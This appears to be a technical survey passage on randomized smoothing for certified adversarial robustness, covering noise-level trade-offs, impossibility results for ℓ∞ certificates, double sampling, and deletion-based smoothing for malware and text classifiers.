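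Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, prove that smoothing shrinks cone-shaped decision regions in any number of dimensions. The cone's tip moves inward by a distance proportional to the noise level σ. With two classes, every cone narrower than a half-space shrinks. With more classes, their proof covers only sufficiently narrow cones, but for data like CIFAR-10 these include any cone whose sides make an angle of less than 83.2° with its axis. The certificate is also weaker for narrow cones. In 25 dimensions, the best certified radius over all noise levels reaches 84% of the true distance to the cone's surface at an angle of 80°, but at most 49% at 10°.

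### A ball in many dimensions

When the input has D dimensions, the class is a ball instead of an interval, made up of all inputs within distance w of a center. A noisy copy of the center stays in the class if its noise vector is shorter than w. Each coordinate adds about σ² to the vector's squared length, so the length is close to σ√D. Once σ√D exceeds w, most noisy copies fall outside the ball, and the class disappears from the smoothed detector's output.

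| Dimensions D | Noise level at which the class disappears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48w |
| 3 | 0.65w |
| 50 | 0.14w |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 0.018w |

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the class must have vanished once σ exceeds w√(c/D), where c is the number of classes. For two classes, this bound is about 1.4 times the exact value in high dimensions. They also note that with more than two classes, certificates disappear earlier than predictions. With ten classes, 30% of the votes may be enough to win, but the usual certificate requires more than half.

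In their plot, the certified radius at the center of the ball first rises with σ and then falls. If p_A were known exactly, the radius would fall from the start, as it does for the interval, so the rise must come from a limit on p_A, such as the one that sampling imposes. This limit is severe in high dimensions. A ball-shaped CIFAR-10 class disappears from the smoothed classifier's output unless σ is below 0.018w, and sampling 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ. An image at the center therefore gets a certified radius of less than 0.07w, even though the boundary is at distance w.

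Real classes may not depend on all D directions. If only k of them matter and the class extends without limit in the others, noise in those other directions doesn't change the label, and the smoothed classifier can still output the class until the noise level reaches about w/√k. The half-space is the extreme case, with one relevant direction and a boundary on only one side. A classifier can therefore tolerate more noise if it ignores fine detail.

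Cohen and colleagues use this idea to show that σ can grow with image resolution. Take a classifier for small images and apply it to images with twice the height and width by first averaging every block of four pixels. Averaging halves the standard deviation of the noise, so we can double σ without changing p_A, and the certified radius doubles. But enlarging an alteration along with the image turns each changed pixel into four, which also doubles the alteration's ℓ2 length, so the larger radius covers the same visible changes as before.

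Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 all lie within √D/2 of a uniformly gray image. If the region that a classifier assigns to a class also lies within that distance of the gray image, a theorem by Mohapatra and colleagues implies that no image in the class can have a certificate once σ reaches 0.708, whatever D is.

But Cohen and colleagues certified a third of their ImageNet photographs at radius 1 with σ = 1. The limit applies to classifiers whose classes end where the images end, which cannot be true of those networks because they were trained on noisy images. At σ = 1, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 55, so almost every noisy copy lies far outside the ball of radius 28 that contains all real images. A network trained on such copies learns to label them, so its classes extend well beyond the range of real images.

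### Classes that disappear first

Since the loss depends on a class's shape and surroundings, the same noise can remove one class but not another. Mohapatra and colleagues first tested this on networks trained without noise. On clean CIFAR-10 images, class accuracy ranged from 78% to 96%. After smoothing with σ = 0.12, accuracy was 24% or lower for eight of the ten classes and 100% for the best class. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was zero for eight classes and 98% for the best. A classifier that gives nearly every image the same label would produce such figures, so these networks had become almost constant at a noise level that Cohen and colleagues use routinely. On ImageNet, accuracy for the median class fell from 78% to 10% at σ = 0.25 and to zero at σ = 0.5.

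Networks trained on noisy images continue to predict their different classes at much higher noise levels, but the gap between classes still widens as the noise increases. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at noise levels up to 3. In the table, the third column from the right counts every misclassified image as having a radius of zero. The last column gives the clean accuracy, which we can calculate from the two columns before it.

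| Noise level σ | Worst class, accuracy | Best class, accuracy | Mean radius, all images | Mean radius, correct images | Implied clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.34 | 82% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 82% | 0.51 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 1 | 21% | 73% | 0.50 | 1.07 | 47% |
| 2 | 5% | 53% | 0.38 | 1.40 | 27% |
| 3 | 1% | 41% | 0.32 | 1.80 | 18% |

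The implied accuracies are within two percentage points of those Cohen and colleagues measured at the first four noise levels, which confirms their result with separately trained networks. Over the wider range of σ, however, more noise increases the mean radius over all images only up to σ = 0.5. From σ = 1 on, it lowers both that mean and clean accuracy. The mean radius over correctly classified images keeps rising, but it covers fewer and easier images each time. At σ = 3, the network classifies only 18% of the images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

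In one set of runs, accuracy for cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1. At σ = 1, accuracy was highest for ships, at 68%. The overall clean accuracy of 47% doesn't show how poorly the classifier does on cats. In a safety application, poor accuracy on one class could matter more than the average, since that class may be the one the operator wants to detect.

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the gap to shrinking regions. This is convincing for the networks trained without noise, because only the smoothing changed. For the networks trained with noise, part of the gap may have a simpler cause, which is that noise hides the details that distinguish cats from dogs, while a ship on open water differs from most other classes in its overall shape and color. This would also make cats disappear first, whatever the shape of their region.

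### What training on noisy images changes

Networks need training on noisy images because the noise moves a photograph far from the original. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at σ = 0.5 the noise has a length of about 194, roughly a hundred times the largest radius that smoothing can certify at that noise level. A network trained only on clean photographs cannot be expected to label such images correctly.

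Ideally, training would maximize the logarithm of the correct class's average probability over noisy copies of an image. The usual procedure maximizes the average of the logarithms instead. Cohen and colleagues justify this by showing that the average of the logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so raising it also raises a lower bound on the ideal quantity.

Training loss and certified radius can still rank images differently. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 90% of one image's noisy copies and 0.01 on the rest, and a probability of 0.625 on every noisy copy of a second image. The standard training loss is about 0.47 for both. But the smoothed classifier counts only which class wins on each copy, so p_A, the share of copies on which the correct class wins, is 0.9 for the first image and 1 for the second. At σ = 0.5, the first image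 has a certified radius of 0.64, and the second has a radius of 1.91, the largest that the sampling can certify. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training directly for certified accuracy would do better.

Noise training can also create unequal classes by itself. Place half of all inputs at 0 and call them class 1. Class 2 has 40% of the inputs at −0.1 and 10% at 0.9. Without noise, a classifier can separate the two classes perfectly. With noise, the best label for a copy near −0.1 depends on which cluster more probably produced it, and the cluster at 0 is larger. The boundary between them lies at

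−0.05 − 2.23σ².

Once σ exceeds 0.15, this boundary is past −0.1, and the smoothed classifier assigns the main cluster of class 2 to class 1. Accuracy for class 2 falls from 100% to 20%, while accuracy for class 1 does not fall. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that for data of this kind the region of the compact class grows in proportion to σ². They conclude that noise training partly offsets the shrinking caused by smoothing, because it enlarges compact classes, but that at high noise levels it enlarges some of them so much that they displace other classes.

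Mohapatra and colleagues also checked whether the gap arises because training usually draws only one noisy copy of each image. With 10 or 25 copies, the worst CIFAR-10 class improved from 46% to about 52% at σ = 0.5, and from 22% to about 28% at σ = 1. With 50 copies, it dropped to 0% at σ = 0.5 and 3% at σ = 1. They take this as a sign of a fundamental problem with noise training. But more copies give a more accurate estimate of the same objective, so the sudden drop between 25 and 50 copies could also mean that these networks failed to train well.

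#### When noise rules out the correct labels

The theorem of Gao and colleagues on lost labelings also applies to training with noise. They model this training as a vote in which the noise density determines how much each training example influences the points around it. The model can reproduce a labeling in which one example differs from all the rest only if that example's density at its own location exceeds the sum of the other examples' densities there. This condition sets the critical noise level, which is 0.85 for the inputs −1, 0 and 1 in the earlier example.

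Above that level, a classifier trained with noise cannot produce some labelings, but it may still be able to produce the correct one. If it can, Gao and colleagues note that noise can even help, since a classifier with fewer labelings to choose from needs fewer examples to find the right one. The theorem therefore does not predict how much accuracy a classifier will lose on a particular collection of images. It also applies to the model of noise training and not to smoothing itself, which depends on how the classifier behaves on inputs outside the training set.

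Their experiments on four image collections support the broader pattern. As σ rose, clean accuracy fell steadily on all four, while accuracy under attack first rose from near zero and then declined. They measured the latter with actual attacks, so neither sampling nor a cautious certificate explains its decline at high noise. At small noise levels, noise training alone gave almost as much robustness as smoothing, though against a different attack and without a guarantee.

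#### How much noise to use in training

Cohen and colleagues recommend training with the same σ used for smoothing. When they smoothed at σ = 0.5, every other training σ they tried gave lower certified accuracy, and training with too little noise lowered it more than training with too much.

Pal and Sulam (2023) argue in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* that this advice does not hold for all data. They study binary classification and assume that training finds the best possible classifier for the noisy data. The result depends on what they call the interference distance, roughly the average distance between separate regions of the same class. Any training noise increases the smoothed classifier's error on clean inputs if these regions are far apart, but some noise can reduce it if they are close together.

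Adding noise in both training and smoothing can erase a class. Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line, with the inner class within w of zero and the outer class everywhere else. A classifier trained without noise learns the interval exactly, and smoothing with σ = 1.2w shrinks its half-width to 0.80w. If the classifier is also trained with σ = 1.2w, it learns a half-width of only 0.80w before smoothing. Smoothing then eliminates the interval, so the smoothed classifier always outputs the outer class.

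Now let the inner class consist of three intervals close together, from −2 to −1, from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 1 to 2, and smooth with σ = 2.5. Three levels of training noise give different results:

- With no training noise, only 42% of the noisy copies of the center fall in any of the intervals, so the class disappears.
- With training noise of 0.5, the base model fills the two gaps and learns a single interval from −1.97 to 1.97. The center's score rises to 0.57, and the smoothed class covers the inputs from about −1.4 to 1.4. This includes the gaps, which belong to the other class, but the total error is still lower than when the class is lost.
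- With training noise of 2.5, the same level as in smoothing, the inner class never has a majority and the base model doesn't learn it at all.

The best training noise level here is well below the smoothing noise level. Pal and Sulam's experiments on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits suggest that real images have a small interference distance, so training with noise does help. Their results also improved when the two noise levels were allowed to differ. This doesn't directly contradict Cohen and colleagues, who measured certified accuracy, because Pal and Sulam's theory concerns errors on clean inputs. A classifier can label more clean images correctly but with smaller voting margins. An operator who needs both kinds of accuracy would have to measure both at several training noise levels for each smoothing level.

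## Small changes to every pixel

When an attacker changes every pixel of a photograph by a barely visible amount, the changes add up to a large ℓ2 distance. The *ℓ∞ distance* between two images is the largest change in any one pixel value, and a common limit for the attacker is ε = 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255. To certify images against such attacks, the operator must raise the noise level σ in proportion to √D, where D is the number of pixel values.

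### How the noise grows with the image

If an attacker shifts all D values by ε, the squared length of the change is Dε², so its ℓ2 length is ε√D. The Gaussian certificate R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) has to reach that far, which means

σ ≥ ε√D / Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The table applies this to CIFAR-10 images (D = 3,072) and to color photographs of 224 by 224 pixels (D = 150,528). The last column gives the lowest σ that can work with 100,000 noisy copies, even if all of them get the correct label.

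| Image | Shift per pixel ε | ℓ2 length ε√D | σ needed at p_A = 0.99 | Lowest possible σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 224 × 224 | 2/255 | 3.04 | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| 224 × 224 | 8/255 | 12.17 | 5.23 | 3.19 |

Pixel values run only from 0 to 1. At σ = 0.75, someone who sees one noisy pixel value and guesses whether the original was 0 or 1 is right 75% of the time. At σ = 5.23, they are right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

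Noise hides less of a photograph as a whole than of any single pixel, because averaging neighboring pixels reduces the noise. Averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels turns the 224-pixel photograph into a 32-pixel thumbnail and divides the noise by seven, from 5.23 to 0.75, the same level as in the CIFAR-10 image in the table. Large shapes and areas of color survive, but fine detail is lost.

Even the CIFAR-10 noise level lowers accuracy considerably, since it lies between the two highest levels that Cohen and colleagues tested, where clean accuracy was 66% and 47%. Smaller shifts can be certified with less loss of accuracy. Using σ = 0.12, Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images against shifts of 2/255, at a clean accuracy of 78.8%. The methods without smoothing that they compared certified at most 54.0%. They point out that even their own result, for a change of two brightness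 steps, falls short of what a security-critical task would need.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Four papers from 2020 concluded, under different assumptions, that replacing Gaussian noise with another distribution does not give good ℓ∞ guarantees in high dimensions. Cohen and colleagues had suspected in 2019 that other distributions would give guarantees for other distances as naturally as Gaussian noise does for ℓ2.

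*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) covers a large class of noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels. It uses ℓp distances, which raise the size of each pixel's change to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. The largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/D^(1/2 − 1/p), where D is the number of pixels. This bound is constant for p = 2 and becomes 1/√D for ℓ∞.

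A short argument gives the ℓ∞ result. Suppose the noise in each pixel value has a continuous distribution that is symmetric about zero, with standard deviation σ. Take a base model that looks only at average brightness and gives the correct class unless the noisy copy is brighter than the original image by more than t. Averaging D independent noise values leaves a standard deviation of only σ/√D. We choose t so that the clean score is p_A. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, then gives

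1 − p_A ≤ σ² / (2Dt²), and therefore t ≤ σ / √(2D(1 − p_A)).

If an attacker brightens every pixel by slightly more than t, more than half of the copies get the wrong class. A certificate based only on p_A has to allow for this base model, so it cannot cover a shift larger than the limit on t. At p_A = 0.99, this limit is 7.1σ/√D, and Gaussian noise achieves 2.3σ/√D. Changing the shape of the noise could at best roughly triple the radius at the same σ.

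Noise spread evenly over a cube can do much worse than Gaussian noise, even though the permitted changes have the same shape. If even one pixel value in a noisy copy falls outside the cube around the original image, the copy must have come from the shifted image. For a shift of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Blum and colleagues' formula for this noise implies that a total variation distance of 0.5 requires a standard deviation of about 40, compared with 1.3 for Gaussian noise.

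The brightness argument assumes independent noise. Correlated noise can defeat that attack with little noise, because adding the same random number to every pixel hides a uniform change in brightness, whatever the size of the image. The attacker can respond by brightening half of the pixels and darkening the other half. Blum and colleagues construct more than D/2 such patterns, all perpendicular to one another. The noise has to hide every pattern, and because they are perpendicular, the squared noise needed for each one adds up.

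Their theorem therefore covers any noise distribution added to the image, provided that it is the same for all images and that the guarantee holds for every base classifier whose top class leads by more than δ. For ℓ∞, the average squared noise per pixel value must be at least

ε²D(1 − δ) / (800δ²).

They also prove that the noise variance must grow in proportion to D for at least 99% of individual pixels. Gaussian noise with σ proportional to √D achieves this rate, so certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √D is close to the best possible method of this kind.

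The theorem is more useful for showing how the required noise grows than for estimating its actual level, because Blum and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants. For the 224-pixel photograph at ε = 8/255 and a lead of 0.98 (p_A = 0.99), the formula requires a typical noise of only 0.06 per pixel value. They also conclude that independent noise must be heavy-tailed, meaning very large values are unusually common. But a wide Gaussian, which is not heavy-tailed, also satisfies their inequality, because the inequality has to hold only at some point in the tail.

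#### Does more noise make the classifier useless?

Whether heavy noise ruins a smoothed classifier depends on whether the task needs the fine detail that extra pixels add. Blum and colleagues conclude that in high dimensions the noise will eventually dominate the image and make the classifier trivial, but their own experiment suggests that this does not always happen. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy were similar for all three sizes. This fits the predicted growth in noise, but it also means that doubling σ reduced accuracy only slightly, because the larger images repeated the same information over more pixels.

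*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* builds usefulness into its theorem. A smoothing scheme must meet two conditions:

- **Robustness:** if any base model has a clean score of at least 1/2 + s, its score stays at or above 1/2 after every change smaller than ε.
- **Accuracy:** for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base model has smoothed scores that differ by at least ℓ.

If s/ℓ is below a certain constant, the ℓ∞ radius ε is at most a constant times 1/√D. The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions and shows that no such map can preserve ℓ∞ distances well. The result covers every smoothing scheme, even one that chooses a different noise distribution for each input.

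The accuracy condition is demanding for ℓ∞, although the paper calls it very mild. Two images that differ only in one pixel value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so the smoothed scores must be able to separate them. At σ = 5.23, their scores can differ by at most 0.08. But the noisy copies of two 224-pixel photographs with a typical difference of 0.2 per pixel value almost never overlap, even at this noise level. If the accuracy condition applied only to images that differ substantially across many pixels, Gaussian noise with σ proportional to √D could satisfy both conditions at any resolution. The theorem therefore rules out large ℓ∞ certificates for a system that must preserve single-pixel differences, but not for every useful image classifier.

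*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) derives certificates for ℓp distances using generalized Gaussian noise, a family that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise. It does this by bounding the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For ℓ4, the resulting condition contains a term proportional to ε²√D/σ², so the radius shrinks like 1/D^(1/4), the same rate as for independent noise above. Taken alone, the formula limits what this divergence can prove, but it doesn't rule out a better certificate for the same noise.

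### Certificates that use more than the clean score

Part of the loss comes from the certificate, which must hold even for crude base models, such as one that classifies photographs by average brightness alone. If further measurements rule out such worst cases, the operator can certify a larger radius with the same noise.

The example with three noisy copies from the start shows how much one more measurement can help. Copies a, b and c have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the original input, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 under the attacked one. If the operator knows only that the clean score is 0.8, the attacked score could be as low as 0.4. Suppose the operator keeps the same noise and base model but also samples only b and c, and finds that they always score 1. Then the score of a must be 0.6, and the attacked score is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.96.

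*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a certificate for images. The method measures the base model's score under the smoothing noise and again under a second distribution, such as the same noise restricted to vectors of length at most T. It then searches for the lowest score under attack that is consistent with both measurements. In principle, one extra distribution is enough to find the exact safe distance of a two-class smoothed classifier, but that distribution would have to cover exactly the region that the base model assigns to one class, which nobody knows for a large network.

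#### A radius that grows with √D

Their main theorem assumes that the base model labels every noisy copy correctly when its noise is shorter than T, apart from a set of probability zero. T is the length below which a fixed share of Gaussian noise vectors fall, for instance half of them. The smoothing noise must also be of a special type. Ordinary Gaussian noise vectors in high dimensions nearly all have a length close to σ√D, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues use a distribution whose lengths vary much more. Under these conditions, and for sufficiently large D, they prove an ℓ2 radius of at least

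0.02σ√D.

This corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ at any resolution. It is consistent with the impossibility theorems because the second measurement excludes most of the base models they allow. If D is large enough in both cases, the formula gives an ℓ2 radius of 1.1σ for a CIFAR-10 image and 7.8σ for a 224×224 photograph. The standard certificate at p_A = 0.99 gives 2.3σ for both.

Since T is close to σ√D, the assumption requires the base model to give one label to almost everything in a huge ball around the image. Two images of different classes can both satisfy this only if their balls don't overlap, so they must be at least about 2σ√D apart. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most √D apart, which limits σ to about 0.5 and the guaranteed shift to 0.01, or 2.6/255. If the two images typically differ by 0.3 per pixel value, the guaranteed shift falls below 1/255.

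Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the condition on ImageNet by sampling and found that a well-trained network may satisfy it for a significant share of images. Sampling cannot detect a small region with the wrong label, so their practical method uses confidence bounds for both scores instead of relying on the condition. This keeps the certificate valid but removes most of the growth with √D.

They compared both certificates on 1,000 test images per collection, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The table gives certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2 for networks trained with noise in the usual way. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.

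| Images | Equivalent shift per pixel | Standard certificate | Double sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 18.2/255 | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.2/255 | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.3/255 | 13.7% | 18.7% |

With better training methods, double sampling certified up to 18.7% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75, just enough to cover a shift of 8/255 per pixel. The standard certificate reached 17.0% for the same network. On ImageNet, double sampling raised the best result from 8.5% to 10.4% at a radius of 3, the largest reported, which covers shifts of just under 2/255. These gains require no extra noise, but they are much smaller than the theorem might suggest. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training and the standard certificate does as well or slightly better. They suspect that training designed for double sampling could change this.

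*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) derives a bound that appears to grow faster than √D, but finds it essentially equivalent to the earlier one. No certified bound could keep growing faster than √D, because the ℓ∞ radius would eventually exceed the range of pixel values.

#### Slopes and known structure

The operator can also measure how steeply the smoothed score changes at the input. The worst-case base model behind the Gaussian certificate has the steepest slope possible for its clean score, so a smaller measured slope rules it out. In 2020, Mohapatra et al. and Levine et al. developed certificates that use this slope. According to Li, Zhang et al., the improvement over the Gaussian certificate is relatively small in practice and requires many samples. An earlier algorithm by Dvijotham et al. uses much more information about the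 base model's outputs, but *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* reports that it is 100 times slower than methods that use only the clean score.

A known limit on the base model's slope would remove the dependence on D. Suppose an ℓ∞ change of size ε can alter the base model's score by at most Lε. If we add the same noise vector to the original and the attacked image, their scores still differ by at most Lε, and so do the averages over all noise vectors. With L = 5, a shift of 8/255 could lower a clean score of 0.99 only to 0.83, at any resolution or noise level. But the operator would have to prove the value of L for the whole network, which is the verification problem that smoothing was meant to avoid, and with that proof the base model would have the same guarantee without any noise.

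### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the number of dimensions before smoothing, for instance with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in such a low-dimensional space, which stops an attacker from exploiting features that matter little in the data but make the classifier vulnerable.

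Suppose the system first shrinks a photograph from 224 to 32 pixels a side, then adds noise at σ = 0.75. With p_A = 0.99, it can certify changes to the thumbnail of up to 1.74 in ℓ2 distance. A fine checkerboard pattern that alters every pixel of the photograph by 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of 194, but it almost cancels within each block of pixels that becomes one thumbnail pixel. The thumbnail changes by only about 0.57, which is within the certified distance. A certificate based only on p_A, for noise added to the full photograph, could not cover this attack.

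Adding noise to the thumbnail instead of the photograph does not help certify a larger uniform change in brightness, because averaging leaves the change intact. A shift of 8/255 in the photograph is still a shift of 8/255 in the thumbnail, with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Adding noise of 5.23 to the photograph and then shrinking it would produce the same noisy thumbnails. Working with thumbnails therefore enlarges the set of changes that the operator can certify, but the largest certified shift of all pixels stays the same. The thumbnail must also contain enough detail for the task.

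*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead proves an ℓ2 certificate for the original image by smoothing in lower-dimensional spaces. It aims to slow the decline of the certified radius as images get larger. Both lines of work remain current; *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) cites projected smoothing and double sampling.

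### Telling a loose certificate from lost information

When the certified radius is small, attacking the smoothed classifier can help show whether a better proof could enlarge it. If an attack of size r changes the classifier's decision, no certificate for that classifier can extend beyond r at that input. If even the strongest attacks fail at sizes well beyond the certified radius, the certificate may be loose, and further measurements of the base model could help tighten it.

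If noise removes the difference between two images, no measurement can recover it. Suppose two photographs of different classes are identical except in a patch of 10 by 10 values, where they differ by 0.5, so their ℓ2 distance is 5. At σ = 0.5, the distributions of their noisy copies barely overlap, and a base model can separate them almost perfectly. At σ = 5.23, the total variation bound limits the difference between their smoothed scores to 0.37. Double sampling would change what the operator can prove about these scores, but not the scores themselves.

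A certificate that proves the required radius at a lower σ can still improve accuracy indirectly, because the operator can add less noise and keep more of the image. For shifts of 8/255 on full-size photographs, the standard certificate requires a σ of at least 3.19 with 100,000 copies. A better certificate would have to work at a small fraction of that σ before fine details such as the patch became easy to distinguish.

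## Deleting parts of programs and texts, and setting the noise for each input

An attacker can change the length of a program or text by inserting or removing tokens. The masking certificate doesn't cover such changes, but a certificate based on deleting tokens instead of masking them can. On long programs, the smoothing kernel can delete 99.5% of the input with little loss of accuracy. The same rate would leave nothing of most short sentences, so it makes sense to set the noise level separately for each input. But an attacker who changes the input may then also change its noise level.

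### Why deletion certifies insertions

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) smooths MalConv, a neural network that reads a Windows program as a string of bytes and labels it malicious or benign. The smoothing kernel deletes each byte independently with probability β and joins the remaining bytes into a shorter string. A second version deletes whole machine instructions.

The guarantee covers the *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. If an attacker inserts n bytes into a program x, the kernel deletes all of them with probability βⁿ, and what remains has the same distribution as a noisy copy of x. The attacked score is therefore at least βⁿp_A, wherever the bytes were inserted. If the attacker removes n bytes instead, the reverse argument gives a lower limit of 1 − (1 − p_A)/βⁿ. For n substitutions, the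 limit is p_A − (1 − βⁿ), which is the lowest of the three whenever it is positive. The radius for any mixture of edits is therefore the same as for masking, ⌊log(1 − p_A + τ) / log β⌋, so at equal clean scores, deletion noise adds protection against insertions and deletions without reducing the radius. The full proof uses the longest common subsequence of the two programs, because a noisy copy that keeps only parts of it could have come from either program. Sorting the copies by their ratio is impractical here because many different deletions produce the same copy, so the certificate may not be the best possible. Even so, Huang and colleagues found that deletion gave higher certified accuracy than masking at every radius when both used the same rate. Deletion also shortens the input, which made training almost five times faster at β = 0.9.

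### Accuracy at each deletion rate

The tests used two collections of programs. Sleipnir2 combines malware from a public repository with benign programs from a Windows 7 machine. VTFeed contains malware and benign programs collected over two weeks from the scanning service VirusTotal. The table uses a threshold τ of 1/2 and 4,000 noisy copies of each program for the certificate. The ceiling is the radius at a perfect clean score.

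| Deletion rate β | Accuracy, Sleipnir2 | Accuracy, VTFeed | Median radius in bytes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.9% | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | – | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | – | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | – | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | – | 688 | 692 |

On Sleipnir2, raising β from 90% to 99.5% increases the median certified radius more than twentyfold and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. At β = 99.5%, the detector correctly classifies 91% of programs with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. Raising β further to 99.9% lowers accuracy by another 13 points.

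Part of that drop may come from training, which always left at least 500 bytes in a noisy copy. The radii that Huang and colleagues report as shares of file size imply that a typical Sleipnir2 program has about 250,000 bytes. At β = 99.9%, only about 250 of them remain, so the network would have to classify copies shorter than any it was trained on.

Most of the lost accuracy is on malware, because the base model was tuned to flag only 0.5% of benign programs. If that rate still held at β = 99.9%, the detector missed or abstained on roughly a quarter to a third of the malware. The median radius of 688 doesn't show this, since it covers both classes and includes programs with the wrong label.

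A lower threshold favors malware, as in the detector of Chen and colleagues. At β = 99.5%, lowering τ from 50% to 5% raised the median radius for malware from 137 to 578 bytes and cut it for benign programs from 137 to 10. Lowering τ further to 0.5% reduced the malware radius to 506 bytes, although the ceiling rose to 1,057. Each time τ was lowered, the base model had to flag fewer copies to keep false alarms at 0.5%. The radius formula implies that its miss rate on the median malicious program rose from about 0.5% to 7%.

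Even a guarantee against changes of a few hundred bytes covers only the smallest published attacks. Two attacks that alter program headers change a median of 17 and 58 bytes, but they fooled the unprotected detector on fewer than 1% of programs. The more successful attacks change between 17,000 and 2.1 million bytes. One of them, GAMMA, appends sections of benign programs. At β = 97%, it succeeded on 54% of the Sleipnir2 malware and all of the VTFeed malware in the test.

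### What evidence survives

A program can lose most of its bytes and keep its label if the evidence for that label appears in it many times. Chen and colleagues obtained the same effect by repeating a request five times. But a deletion rate of 99.5% would leave 90% of the copies of a 20-word sentence empty.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the high accuracy may come from repetition or from signals that survive deletion, such as file size and the frequency of each byte value. Their results fit the second explanation better.

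Repeated byte patterns are unlikely to explain this accuracy. At β = 99.5%, a given four-byte pattern survives intact with probability 0.005⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even if a program contained the pattern 10,000 times, only about six in a million copies with bytes randomly deleted would still include it. Deleting whole instructions should preserve far more of these patterns, because the remaining instructions stay intact, but accuracy was only slightly higher, at 96.8% compared with 96.5% for byte deletion.

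At least one revealing byte could survive often enough if a program contained many of them. Suppose each of K bytes is enough to reveal the malware. The probability that all K are deleted from a copy is β^K. The median malicious program has a radius of 137 at β = 99.5%, which requires the detector to miss fewer than about 0.3% of copies, so K would have to be at least 1,100. So many single bytes probably couldn't each be decisive, since benign programs contain the same 256 byte values. A detector that measures the proportions of byte values needs no decisive byte, and it can estimate those proportions from the about 1,250 bytes that remain.

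Length alone doesn't explain the results. VTFeed programs are about twice as long as those in Sleipnir2, but deleting 99% of their bytes lowers accuracy by 12 points, compared with less than one point on Sleipnir2. The two classes in Sleipnir2 come from different sources, so crude statistics may separate them more easily than the classes in VTFeed. An attacker can shift such statistics by appending a lot of benign material, which may help explain GAMMA's success.

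At β = 99.9%, 1,000 copies together draw on about 63% of the program, because the random samples overlap. Huang and colleagues say the copies draw on almost all of it. More importantly, the base model labels each copy separately, so it cannot combine clues from different copies.

### One deletion rate for short and long texts

A fixed deletion rate suits only inputs with similar amounts of evidence. Suppose a text contains K decisive words, and the base model gives the right label if at least one of them remains and the wrong label if all are deleted. These are the results of a majority vote at two deletion rates.

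| Decisive words K | Clean score at β = 82% | Radius | Clean score at β = 98% | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 2 | 0.18 | wrong label |
| 100 | almost 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 22 |

The lower rate wastes most of the second text's potential radius, and the higher one ruins the first text.

*AdaptDel*, by four of the same researchers, sets the rate by the number of words. *CERT-ED* (2024) had already applied deletion at a fixed rate to text classification. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, instead delete each word of an n-word text with probability

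β(n) = max(β_min, 1 − k/n).

Long texts therefore keep about k words on average, whatever their length. For IMDB film reviews, β_min is 90% and k is 23. A 1,000-word review has a deletion rate of 97.7%, which raises the radius ceiling from 6 words to 29. Short texts need the minimum rate because a majority vote cannot certify even one edit unless β is above 50%.

An attacker who inserts or removes words also changes the deletion rate, so the certificate has to use the attacked text's rate. It can do this because the rate depends only on length. For each radius, the algorithm tries every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, calculates the new length and rate, and finds the lowest score that any base model consistent with p_A could give. If the new rate is higher, the copies tend to be shorter, and the worst-case model is right on long copies and wrong on short ones. The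 algorithm stops at the first radius where another class could win. These calculations take less than 5% of the certification time.

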